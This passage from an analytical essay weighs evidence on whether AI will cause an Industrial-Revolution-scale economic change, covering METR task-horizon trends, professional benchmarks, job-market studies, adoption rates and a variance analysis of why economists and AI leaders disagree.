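
on top of ordinary growth. The table shows what share of tasks would have to become free within those twenty years:

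| Growth per person | σ = 0.5, move | σ = 0.3, move | σ = 0.5, stay | σ = 0.3, stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (Britain's acceleration, from 1707–1822) | 33% | 43% | 56% | 85% |
| 30% a year (explosive growth) | 92% | 97% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

An industrial-scale acceleration could therefore happen with people still doing most kinds of work, while explosive growth requires AI to do nearly everything. The third of all tasks in the first column also exceeds the 27 percent of the workforce that moved out of British farming in the nineteenth century, so the change in work would match Britain's too.

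Aghion and Bunel's inputs are surprisingly close to that first column. They assume that firms will profitably use AI in 30 percent of the economy's tasks, while Acemoglu assumes about 5 percent. But in Aghion and Bunel's calculation those tasks become only 23 percent cheaper, because AI helps people work faster instead of doing the work by itself for almost nothing. Whether the result is a fraction of a point or a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution therefore depends less on how many tasks use AI than on whether those tasks still need a person, and whether the people AI replaces find equally useful work.

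Even then, the growth would last only as long as there were new tasks to automate. Britain's growth after 1822 didn't fall back twenty years later. To sustain growth as long as Britain did, AI would also have to keep producing new ideas or new workers.

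## Evidence from AI tests, workplaces and job statistics

The growth models leave open whether AI can do tasks without human help, and whether the people it replaces find equally useful work. Test results, company records and job statistics already give partial answers. Forecasters have seen mostly the same evidence but disagree about which parts matter.

### What forecasters say moves them

Karger and colleagues asked respondents to explain their forecasts in writing. Economists' most common themes for growth included productivity gains from automation, the historical trend, the time firms need to adopt AI and reorganize, and the aging workforce. One economist wrote that GDP would hardly change by 2030 because "Power plants and robots need to be built first." Superforecasters were the only group to rely mainly on the historical trend. AI policy researchers worried more than the other groups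 about an investment bubble.

When considering jobs, economists mostly weighed AI replacing workers against workers moving into new occupations. They expected, more than other groups did, that some workers would stop looking for a job once their skills became obsolete. Many forecasters also expected an aging population to reduce labor force participation, so a fall alone would not show that AI had transformed work.

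LEAP's panelists gave similar reasons. Murphy and colleagues describe these reasons as common or rare but don't count them. Panelists who expected rapid progress often cited steady gains in what AI can do. One inferred from METR's tests that AI would manage "weeks or months of work by the late 2020s". Panelists who expected slow progress pointed to training data, the cost of computing and above all energy. On a question about electricity, they listed chips, permits, cooling water and transmission lines. Even so, the median expert expected AI to use 7 percent of US electricity by 2030, up from about 1 percent.

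Panelists who expected white-collar jobs to grow argued that office workers have adapted to every earlier technology. Those who expected a decline replied that office work is mostly handling text and symbols, which language models do well. Some cited layoffs at Intel, Microsoft and Google, but one of these panelists wrote that the companies cut staff "to make room for other investments". The companies may therefore have laid people off to pay for AI, rather than because AI had taken over the work.

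Forecasters who expect fast change mostly cite what AI can do, while those who expect slow change mostly cite economic history. Better AI test scores therefore won't persuade someone whose argument is about infrastructure such as power lines.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

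1. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the agent's *time horizon*.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

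where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 0.8, an invented value. The agent then succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks, at 80 percent of two-hour tasks, and at 95 percent of tasks that take a person 18 minutes. An employer who can't check the results cares much more about the 18 minutes than about the 12 hours.

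The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and agents are usually several times faster. METR's tasks come with full instructions, so the comparison is with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An experienced employee who knows the company's systems would often need less time.

In August 2025, METR measured a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that figure a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. The times humans need for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

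The trend is more reliable than any single measurement. ErnestScribbler reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) with several assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. METR first put the doubling time at about seven months, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four. If horizons double every four months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date of any milestone by only about five months. From 12 hours in February 2026, horizons would reach a working month of 160 hours around May 2027, or in spring 2028 if they double every seven months.

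But some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes recent progress more impressive than the same number of doublings a few years ago.

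In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

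Developers train models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easiest when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Most jobs include work that no program can score, and METR has found that agents do worse on messy tasks.

Time horizons would rise rapidly early in an industrial-scale transformation, but they could also do so early in an ordinary technology boom in which AI never moved beyond checkable tasks. Progress on tasks that require judgment would be better evidence of a transformation, because the largest gains in the growth models come when AI takes over the last tasks that need people.

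### Whether AI speeds up AI research

The most extreme growth forecasts also depend on AI speeding up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this effect at one company. The blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) summarizes the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. According to his summary, Anthropic's AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's own work probably accounts for most of the increase. If so, AI alone has made progress at least 1.5 times as fast, which is less than the doubling many people took from the report.

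Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Some economists expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to stop AI from speeding up research at all. Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2021 analysis of explosive growth, thinks the doubling rules out that view, but that computing power could still become a bottleneck later (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). This is a sensible reading. However, AI research is unusually easy to speed up because most of its experiments run on computers, so a speed-up there is weak evidence of how quickly AI could accelerate drug trials, for example.

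Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so a single doubling in speed doesn't set AI apart from earlier technologies either. Evidence for explosive growth would be a speed-up that kept increasing, to four times and then eight, even if the supply of computing power grew no faster than before.

### Tests on paid work

Other tests use tasks from well-paid professions. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to help build such tests, gave 12 licensed junior accountants simplified versions of real accounting work. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that the accountants scored about 37 percent on average and mostly took 30 minutes to three hours per task. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right, each in under ten minutes and at about a tenth of the cost. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the average accountant.

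That cost is far below the limit in LEAP's definition of AGI, which allows a system to cost five times as much as a person. But the study covered four well-defined tasks, and the accountants' average of 37 percent suggests that these tasks were not typical of junior accountants' work, since few firms would keep an accountant who got most of the work wrong.

AI does less well on longer tasks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that would take a professional several hours, and the best agent scored 75.5 percent. The research firm SemiAnalysis released a test called GDPx in November. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. The best model scored only 12 percent. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on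 GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first.

Scores of 100, 75.5 and 12 percent don't measure what share of the economy AI could run, because each depends on how hard the designers made the test. The drop in scores from short, tidy tasks to long, specialized ones is more informative, and it fits METR's findings. That pattern will probably change soon, given how quickly the accounting scores rose.

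Kan and colleagues left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields. If they are right, AI companies could become very profitable without transforming the economy. In the bottleneck model, making 2 percent of tasks free raises output by no more than about 4 percent. An acceleration on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would require AI to do at least a third of all tasks, so success in ordinary work would be stronger evidence for it than success in quantitative trading.

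If AI can replace accountants on some tasks, the price of that work should fall, and firms should start buying it without paying for a person's time. Test scores can't show whether either change is happening.

### From faster coding to finished software

Programmers adopted AI early, so programming is a good place to look for its economic effects. Max Levchin reported that AI made Affirm's engineers five times as productive. This could mean that they write five times as much code or finish five times as many products, which are very different gains.

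A simple calculation shows how a large gain in coding can shrink before it reaches customers. Suppose, for illustration, that writing code makes up a third of the work behind a software release, that AI makes this part five times as fast, and that nothing else changes. Releases then become

1 / (2/3 + 1/15) ≈ 1.36

times as frequent, because deciding what to build, reviewing and testing still take as long as before. If coding made up 90 percent of the work, releases would become about 3.6 times as frequent. This is the bottleneck argument applied to a single occupation, and one that AI handles unusually well.

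Demand could also limit the gains. If customers don't want more software, producing it faster adds little to the economy, although firms could use the time they save to cut costs.

Comparing how fast coding and software releases grow over the next few years could help distinguish an ordinary boom from a larger economic transformation. Releases will lag behind coding if AI remains mainly a tool for writing code, but they should keep pace if it also takes over reviewing, testing and planning. In that case, other occupations with the same bottlenecks should follow.

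### Young workers and job openings

The best-known evidence of job losses concerns early-career workers. Karger and colleagues cite a finding by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to others after generative AI became widespread. Older workers in the same occupations saw little effect.

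A fall of this size barely affects national statistics. For illustration, if two million young people worked in those occupations, a 13 percent fall would be 260,000 jobs, or less than 0.2 percent of American employment.

It is also unclear whether AI caused the fall. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI. Something else, such as a general fall in demand for these firms' services, may therefore have affected both groups of firms. This result is the best reason to doubt that AI explains the 13 percent fall, but it isn't conclusive. AI could lead even a firm that doesn't use it to stop hiring beginners, either because the firm expects to use AI soon or because it has lost customers to a competitor that already does.

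The American result is harder to interpret because wages rose in the exposed jobs. Wages usually fall when employers want fewer workers, so Murphy and colleagues suggest that the supply of workers may have shrunk instead, which would usually raise wages. Karger and colleagues, who include several of the same people, think that firms wanted fewer beginners and kept their more experienced staff. Average pay can then rise even if nobody gets a raise, because the average includes fewer low-paid workers. Davis (2026) found much the same pattern across whole sectors. Employment in the most exposed sectors has lagged since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen.

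Newer data link AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to slower growth in job advertisements. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, counted a company as exposed if its share price tended to move with the weekly use of such agents, then compared this exposure with 34.8 million job advertisements by US public companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, roughly the difference between an average company and a fairly exposed one, predicted 2.1 percent slower growth in advertisements over six months and 3.2 percent over nine. After the release of the coding agent Claude Code 2.0, the six-month figure was 4.7 percent. The effect appeared in junior jobs and was not statistically significant for senior ones.

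This study is useful because general AI use predicted nothing once agent use was taken into account, which fits the idea that AI eliminates jobs when it works alone but not when it assists someone. But the exposure measure depends on investors' guesses about which companies AI will affect, and those investors may have marked down companies that were going to hire less anyway. Fewer job advertisements also don't necessarily mean that anyone lost a job.

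Gimbel and colleagues (2025) sorted jobs by their exposure to AI and found the overall mix of occupations broadly stable. If Britain's 27-point shift out of farming were repeated within twenty years, about 1.35 percent of workers would move each year, or 4 percent in three years, which should be visible in the data. At Britain's own pace, under 1 percent would move in three years, which would be easy to miss. The data are therefore evidence against a twenty-year transformation of work that began with ChatGPT, but not against a slower one or one that has yet to start.

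Companies' own reports are consistent with a small effect on staffing so far. About a year ago, 32 percent of respondents to a McKinsey survey thought AI would reduce their company's staff over the following year. When McKinsey asked again this year, 14 percent said it had, according to *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Two thirds reported little or no change.

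### Unemployment and productivity in 2026

US unemployment fell to 4.03 percent in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, even though company payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, treats the payroll figure as ordinary monthly noise. The share of people of prime working age with a job was 80.7 percent, unchanged from October.

The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed also gave forecasts for 2030, which show what they think the early years of rapid AI progress would look like:

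| | Recent figure | 2030, no assumption about AI | 2030, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.0% (November 2026) | 5% | 6% |
| Unemployment, ages 20–24 | 7.9% (2025) | 9.5% | 11% |
| Labor force participation | 62% (February 2026) | 61% | 59% |
| Growth of output per hour, five-year average | 1.9% (2025) | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Growth of total factor productivity, five-year average | 1.0% (2025) | 1.2% | 2.0% |

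Unemployment is a poor way to detect a transformation. A recession could easily raise it by two percentage points, and it would stay low in a transformation that moved most people into other jobs, as Britain's Industrial Revolution did. Low unemployment in 2026 shows only that AI has not caused mass job losses.

Productivity is a better measure, though not for the first few years. One surveyed economist noted that total factor productivity grew by about 1.8 percent a year during the internet boom of the late 1990s. The forecast for rapid AI progress is only 0.2 percentage points higher, a difference that normal fluctuations would hide. Output per hour is a clearer measure. If it grew by 2 percent in each of the first two years, it would have to grow by 4 percent in each of the next three to average 3.2 percent over the five years.

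There is little sign of this yet. In an international survey summarized by Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, executives estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker or hour over the past three years. They expect it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three, which is close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate and far above Acemoglu's. They also reported almost no net effect on employment. These are informed guesses, because executives can't easily separate AI's contribution from other changes. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, finds no acceleration in national productivity since AI's arrival, after adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. Revenue per worker has risen at the seven largest technology companies and stayed flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500.

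Weak productivity doesn't rule out a later surge. Firms that adopt AI spend time retraining staff and redesigning their work, which raises costs immediately but output only later, and official statistics don't count the result as an investment. Another surveyed economist therefore expected productivity to look low at first even if AI eventually raised it substantially. But supporters can use this argument to explain away disappointing figures indefinitely unless they give a date by which the gains should appear.

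GDP growth can also overstate how much AI is transforming the economy. Murphy and colleagues report an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the increase in US demand in the first half of 2025. After allowing for how the economy would have adjusted without the AI boom, he attributed roughly half of GDP growth to the boom. Most of this growth came from building data centers and buying computers, and investment of this kind raises GDP even if the boom later ends in a crash.

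### How fast AI is spreading

Generative AI has spread faster than computers or the internet did. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), found that about 39 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. The internet took two years to reach about 20 percent, and the personal computer took three. The comparison slightly overstates AI's lead, because anyone with a phone could try a chatbot for free, while early computer users had to buy a computer.

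Figures for the use of AI also vary with the definition. In the survey that Orrell summarizes, 78 percent of firms use AI. The World Bank puts the share at 42.7 percent in the United States and 23.4 percent among formal firms in India. Rike and Buchanan report that in an August 2026 survey by the accounting firm PwC, 53 percent of American employees used AI at least a few times a year, but 32 percent used it often.

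Hours matter more for output than the number of users. AI assisted about 4 percent of US work hours in November 2024, and LEAP's median expert expected 18 percent by 2030. If AI saves 27 percent of the labor cost in those hours, as Acemoglu assumed for the tasks in his model, the increase would add

(0.18 − 0.041) × 0.27 ≈ 3.8 percent

to productivity over about six years, or 0.6 points a year. Matching the lowest British growth ratio would take an extra 4.2 points. Even a fourfold increase in the use of AI as an assistant would therefore produce only an ordinary boom.

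Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect AI to spread about as slowly as earlier technologies. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats progress in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products as separate steps. They argue that people and organizations can adopt AI only as fast as they change their habits, so the large economic effects will take decades, as they did with electricity.

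They see the greatest delays where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. They also doubt that exam results are a good guide to performance at work. GPT-4 did very well on the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on METR's judgment tasks did not surprise him, according to Newsroom America.

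Parts of this case have good replies. Employees can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employer to rebuild anything, whereas electric motors brought gains only in a new kind of factory. Businesses can also increase their use quickly. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reports that business users sent its most advanced models 3.5 times as many requests a week in November 2026 as in April. But technical departments led the increase, and they face few of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

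A stronger reply is that firms may no longer have to reorganize to use AI. Companies already know how to take on new employees, and an AI system that could do a whole job might fit in the same way, which was never possible with electricity. The limits METR found in AI's judgment suggest that it can't do whole jobs yet, and even a perfect system would still need permission to prescribe medicine or sign an audit. For most office work, though, whether AI spreads over years or decades depends heavily on whether it can eventually do whole jobs.

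Both sides expect wide use of AI but small effects on output only four years after ChatGPT, so the figures for 2026 are consistent with either view. A rapid rise in AI's share of work hours in hospitals, schools and local government would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they expect the longest delays there.

"AI as Normal Technology" forecasts a larger change than its title suggests. It counts electricity as a normal technology, and it predicts that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI, much as industrialization turned manual workers into operators of machines. If supervising AI became the job of more than a quarter of the workforce over several decades, work would change as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, even if economic growth stayed within its usual range.

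## Why experts disagree

Forecasters can disagree about how good AI will get or about what firms and workers would do with it. One economist may forecast growth of 2.5 percent because they doubt that AI will soon outperform people. Another may expect AI to outperform people soon and still think growth will hardly change.

Summaries of the debate often treat the pace of AI progress and the barriers to adoption as one dispute. Carnegie Endowment's *The AI Labor Debate*, for example, places Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Anton Korinek among "the alarmed", and Narayanan and Kapoor among "the patient". Other researchers have tried to separate the two issues and have reached opposite conclusions.

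### The case that they disagree about AI

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares fourteen published forecasts of how much AI will add to growth. They range from 0.07 percentage points a year (Acemoglu) to 30 (the GATE simulator). AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between such forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. Cunningham concluded that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". The economics here includes how fast firms adopt AI and how well it can replace human services.

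A 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh best shows how different assumptions about AI can lead to very different forecasts. In one version, some tasks always remain too complex for AI, and the economy continues as usual. In another, AI takes over every task within twenty years, growth rises to about 18 percent a year, and wages fall by about 85 percent. Both versions use the same economics, so the difference in results comes entirely from the assumption about AI.

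The argument works less well for forecasts closer to ordinary growth. In 2023 Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek calculated that AI could raise productivity by 18 percent over ten years if it made cognitive work, which is 60 percent of the economy, 30 percent more productive. That is about 26 times Acemoglu's estimate. The two estimates differ by a factor of 3 in the share of work that AI can affect and by a factor of 2 in the size of the savings. The largest factor, 4.3, comes from Acemoglu's assumption that using AI will pay in only 23 percent of the tasks it could help with. Whether a tool pays for itself is at least partly an economic question. Brynjolfsson has told Fortune that many of Acemoglu's projections puzzled him, though both later backed the Stanford letter.

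Cunningham's fourteen forecasts are not all independent, and some of their range reflects differences between models rather than between experts' opinions. Economists at the IMF and the European Central Bank reused Acemoglu's method, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model uses his 23 percent figure. At the high end of the range, GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, says he doesn't personally expect 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years.

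### The case that they disagree about the economy

Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim on the economists in their survey. They asked how much of the spread in the forecasts would remain if everyone agreed about AI. Their method, a variance decomposition, splits the total spread of a group's forecasts into parts with different causes. If Y is growth, S the AI scenario and F the forecaster, then

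Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S, F)] + E[Var(E[Y | S, F] | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

E means an average, and Var means a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The first term is each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario. The second is disagreement about growth between forecasters who assume the same scenario. The last is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates. It splits into each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen and the disagreement between forecasters about how likely each scenario is.

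An invented example shows how this works. Cara forecasts growth of 3.2 percent and Dan 2.4 percent, which they could have reached in either of two ways:

| | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If they disagree about AI:* Cara | 30% | 6% | 2% | 3.2% |
| Dan | 10% | 6% | 2% | 2.4% |
| *If they disagree about the economy:* Cara | 20% | 8% | 2% | 3.2% |
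| Dan | 20% | 4% | 2% | 2.4% |

Their overall forecasts don't reveal which kind of disagreement they have. Suppose each of them also has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point within each scenario. The decomposition then gives:

| Part of the variance | Disagree about AI | Disagree about the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 0 | 0.80 |
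| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 2.40 | 2.56 |
| Disagreement about the scenario's probability | 0.16 | 0 |
| Total | 3.56 | 4.36 |

These are the results for the real economists, as percentages of the total variance:

| Part of the variance | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7 | 75.3 | 85.2 | 56.7 |
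| Disagreement within a scenario | 16.1 | 19.4 | 11.6 | 39.7 |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Disagreement about the scenario's probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Disagreement about the economy is more than fifty times as large as disagreement about AI in the growth forecasts, and about two hundred times as large in the participation forecast for 2050. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham is wrong about what divides economists. In their written explanations, economists mostly argued about adoption, demographics and institutions, which fits this conclusion.

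People who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about its effect on economic growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu debate how growth would change once AI can do most of the cognitive work that people do now.

### What the fifty-to-one ratio leaves out

The ratio exaggerates how much the economists disagree about the effects of AI. In the invented example, Cara and Dan are 0.8 points apart in both cases, but their disagreement counts as 0.80 when it is about the economy and 0.16 when it is about AI. The method measures the spread of possible outcomes, and a disagreement about a scenario with a 20 percent chance widens that spread five times as much as it widens the gap between overall forecasts.

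A rough correction multiplies the disagreement within each scenario by that scenario's probability. For growth in 2025–29, the 16.1 percent consists of 5.6 for rapid progress and 10.5 for slower progress. With a 14 percent chance of rapid progress, these become about 0.8 and 9.0. Disagreement about whether rapid AI progress will happen contributes 0.3, so disagreement about what it would do to growth is only two or three times as important.

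The remaining 9.0 is disagreement about an economy without rapid AI progress. Some of it may concern slower AI progress, but economists would also disagree about immigration, trade and aging if AI didn't exist. Their disagreement is still mostly about economics, but much of it may have nothing to do with AI.

Another reason disagreement about the probability of rapid AI progress explains so little of the variance is that the economists expect such progress to have a modest effect. The variance figures imply that they expect average growth to be only about 1 percentage point higher with rapid progress. If they all expected it to be 10 points higher, the same disagreement about probability would produce a hundred times as much variance. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect explosive growth from advanced AI, even though these economists disagree mainly about other things.

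Karger and colleagues also had to make several assumptions to get their result:

- They combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario, because they had not asked for ranges in each. Two economists who differ only over whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore seem to disagree about the economy. This probably accounts for only about 1 percent of the variance in near-term growth, since the economists' medians for the two scenarios are just 0.6 points apart.
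- They fitted a standard curve to each person's answers and dropped people whose answers could not fit together, which excluded 11 to 21 percent of the economists, depending on the question.
- They capped growth at 10 percent a year when measuring the spread. The cap hardly matters for a typical economist, but it hides differences between people who expect 12 percent and people who expect 40.

A bigger problem is that the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms people at most tasks by 2030, left respondents to decide how many tasks AI would not take over. In the bottleneck model, output can rise fourfold if half of all tasks become free and a hundredfold if 90 percent do. Two economists who both use this model but read "most tasks" differently would therefore get very different growth rates, and the decomposition would attribute the difference to disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues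 doubt that this happened much, because the written explanations suggest that respondents pictured similar AI. Those who departed from the scenario usually imagined faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030, while some of the forecasts are for 2050. Respondents who agree about AI in 2030 can still disagree about its progress over the next twenty years, and that disagreement too would count as disagreement about the economy. This may be one reason why disagreement within scenarios accounts for 11.6 percent of the variance in participation forecasts for 2030 but 39.7 percent for 2050.

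Asking experts for new forecasts that assume machines can do every job more cheaply than people would help to show whether they disagree mainly about AI's capabilities. Economists whose forecasts are low because they expect bottlenecks in what AI can do would have to raise them, but those who point to regulation, energy or a preference for human service would not. If most of the disagreement disappeared, it was mainly about what AI will be able to do.

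### Doubt within people, gaps between professions

Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. LEAP's experts are more divided. Across all the questions that let these experts give a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49 percent of the variation to individual forecasters' uncertainty and the rest to disagreement between forecasters. Among the public, individual uncertainty accounts for only 37 percent, so ordinary Americans seem surer of their answers than the experts.

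The contrast with the economists probably comes from the difference in questions. Anyone can look up how much GDP growth has varied since the Second World War, and most people start from that. Many of LEAP's questions have no such record. For example, LEAP asked experts what share of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter of them answered 10 percent or less, and another quarter answered 50 percent or more.

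Profession explains little of the disagreement about AI progress, as the LEAP groups differed hardly more often than chance would predict. Superforecasters and experts gave statistically indistinguishable answers in 69 percent of comparisons, and superforecasters expected less progress in 26 percent. Gaps on particular questions can still be large. The median expert expects driverless cars to provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expects 8 percent. Superforecasters expect more than experts do from AI-discovered drugs, forecasting 45 percent of sales in 2040 compared with the experts' 25 percent.

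Professions differ more about growth. These are medians from the LEAP panel's answers to the economic survey in February 2026:

| LEAP group | Chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | Growth by 2030 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% | 3.0% |
| Industry and policy experts | 23% | 4.0% |
| Computer scientists | 15% | 5.0% |

Computer scientists consider rapid progress the least likely but expect the most growth from it. Disagreement about AI timelines can't explain that. Either computer scientists expect firms to adopt AI faster, or they underestimate how hard it is to speed up a whole economy.

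The two surveys suggest that economists can become much more optimistic about AI without changing their growth forecasts. LEAP's economists gave rapid progress a median probability twice as high as the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues did. Yet both groups forecast overall growth of 2.5 percent by 2030, and LEAP's economists expected slightly less growth if progress was rapid, 3.0 percent against 3.3. The surveys differed in participants and timing, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

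### Why company leaders expect more

The leaders of AI companies disagree with these panels much more than the professions disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues collected the leaders' statements. In January 2025 Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". In May he said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. When a post predicted that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, Elon Musk replied, "Your estimates are about right." Hassabis made his "10 times" the Industrial Revolution comparison the same summer. The median LEAP expert, by contrast, expected white-collar jobs to *grow* by 2 percent by 2030, compared with 6.8 percent if the recent trend continued.

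Amodei's unemployment figure shows how the two kinds of disagreement combine. The economists expect unemployment of about 5 percent in 2030, or 6 percent if AI progress is rapid. The table takes 15 percent, the middle of Amodei's range, as the alternative view of what rapid progress would do:

| Expected unemployment in 2030 | Rapid progress has a 14% chance | Rapid progress is certain |
|---|---|---|
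| Economists' view of its effect | 5.1% | 6% |
| Amodei's view of its effect | 6.4% | 15% |

Persuading the economists that rapid progress is certain would add less than 1 point to their forecast, and persuading them of its effects would add a little over 1. Persuading them of both would add almost 10. Asking which disagreement explains the gap is like asking whether a field's length or its width explains its area. (Amodei said only that unemployment *could* rise this far, so 15 percent may overstate what he expects.)

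The economists' combined forecasts for 2030 under rapid progress have a standard deviation of 3 points. By their standards, 10 percent unemployment, the low end of his range, is therefore unlikely but plausible, while 20 percent is far outside what they consider plausible.

Leaders of AI companies see new models early, which should make them better at predicting what AI will do in the next year or two. This helps much less with predicting unemployment, which depends on thousands of employers that these leaders know no better than economists do. One LEAP panelist said that every job looks easy to people who don't do it.

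Their financial interest doesn't fully explain a forecast like Amodei's, since warning of mass unemployment also invites regulation and public hostility.

Selection may explain the confidence of AI company leaders better than financial incentives do. Few people would found or join a company to build human-level AI if they thought it was a century away, so many of these leaders were probably confident before they had any inside information. If secret results justified their confidence, employees who see those results should share it. In LEAP's original panel, 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the industry group's forecasts of AI progress did not differ systematically from those of the other professions. This is only weak evidence against the inside-knowledge explanation, because most of the group worked elsewhere, few employees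 see all the results their leaders see, and staff at the top laboratories were less likely than others to take part.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may also have missed the people with the most extreme views. The experts who answered disagreed mainly about economics, but that may not be the main source of disagreement between them and the people running AI companies.

### What leading economists say in short polls

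The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school regularly polls prominent American economists and weights their answers by how confident they are. In May 2026 it asked whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026), almost two thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10 percent agreed. More than half, however, agreed that AI would reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, while 13 percent disagreed.

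Comments published by the Clark Center suggest that some panelists expect serious disruption but think unemployment is a poor measure of it. Erik Hurst of Chicago wrote that technologies that displace workers have historically lowered labor force participation rather than raised unemployment, and James Stock of Harvard also thought lower participation was more likely. José Scheinkman of Columbia expected unemployment in countries where wages are rigid, and stagnant or falling pay elsewhere. These panelists could agree about AI and still give different answers about unemployment because they have different labor markets in mind.

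The polls never define "substantial". The economists in the larger survey expected rapid AI progress to raise unemployment by 1 percentage point, and panelists might disagree about whether that is substantial. The Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth* used a more concrete benchmark, asking whether AI would raise income growth substantially more than the internet had. But American productivity growth rose by less than 1 percentage point as the internet spread, and only for about a decade. An economist could therefore strongly agree without expecting anything close to another Industrial Revolution.

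### What interest rates would show

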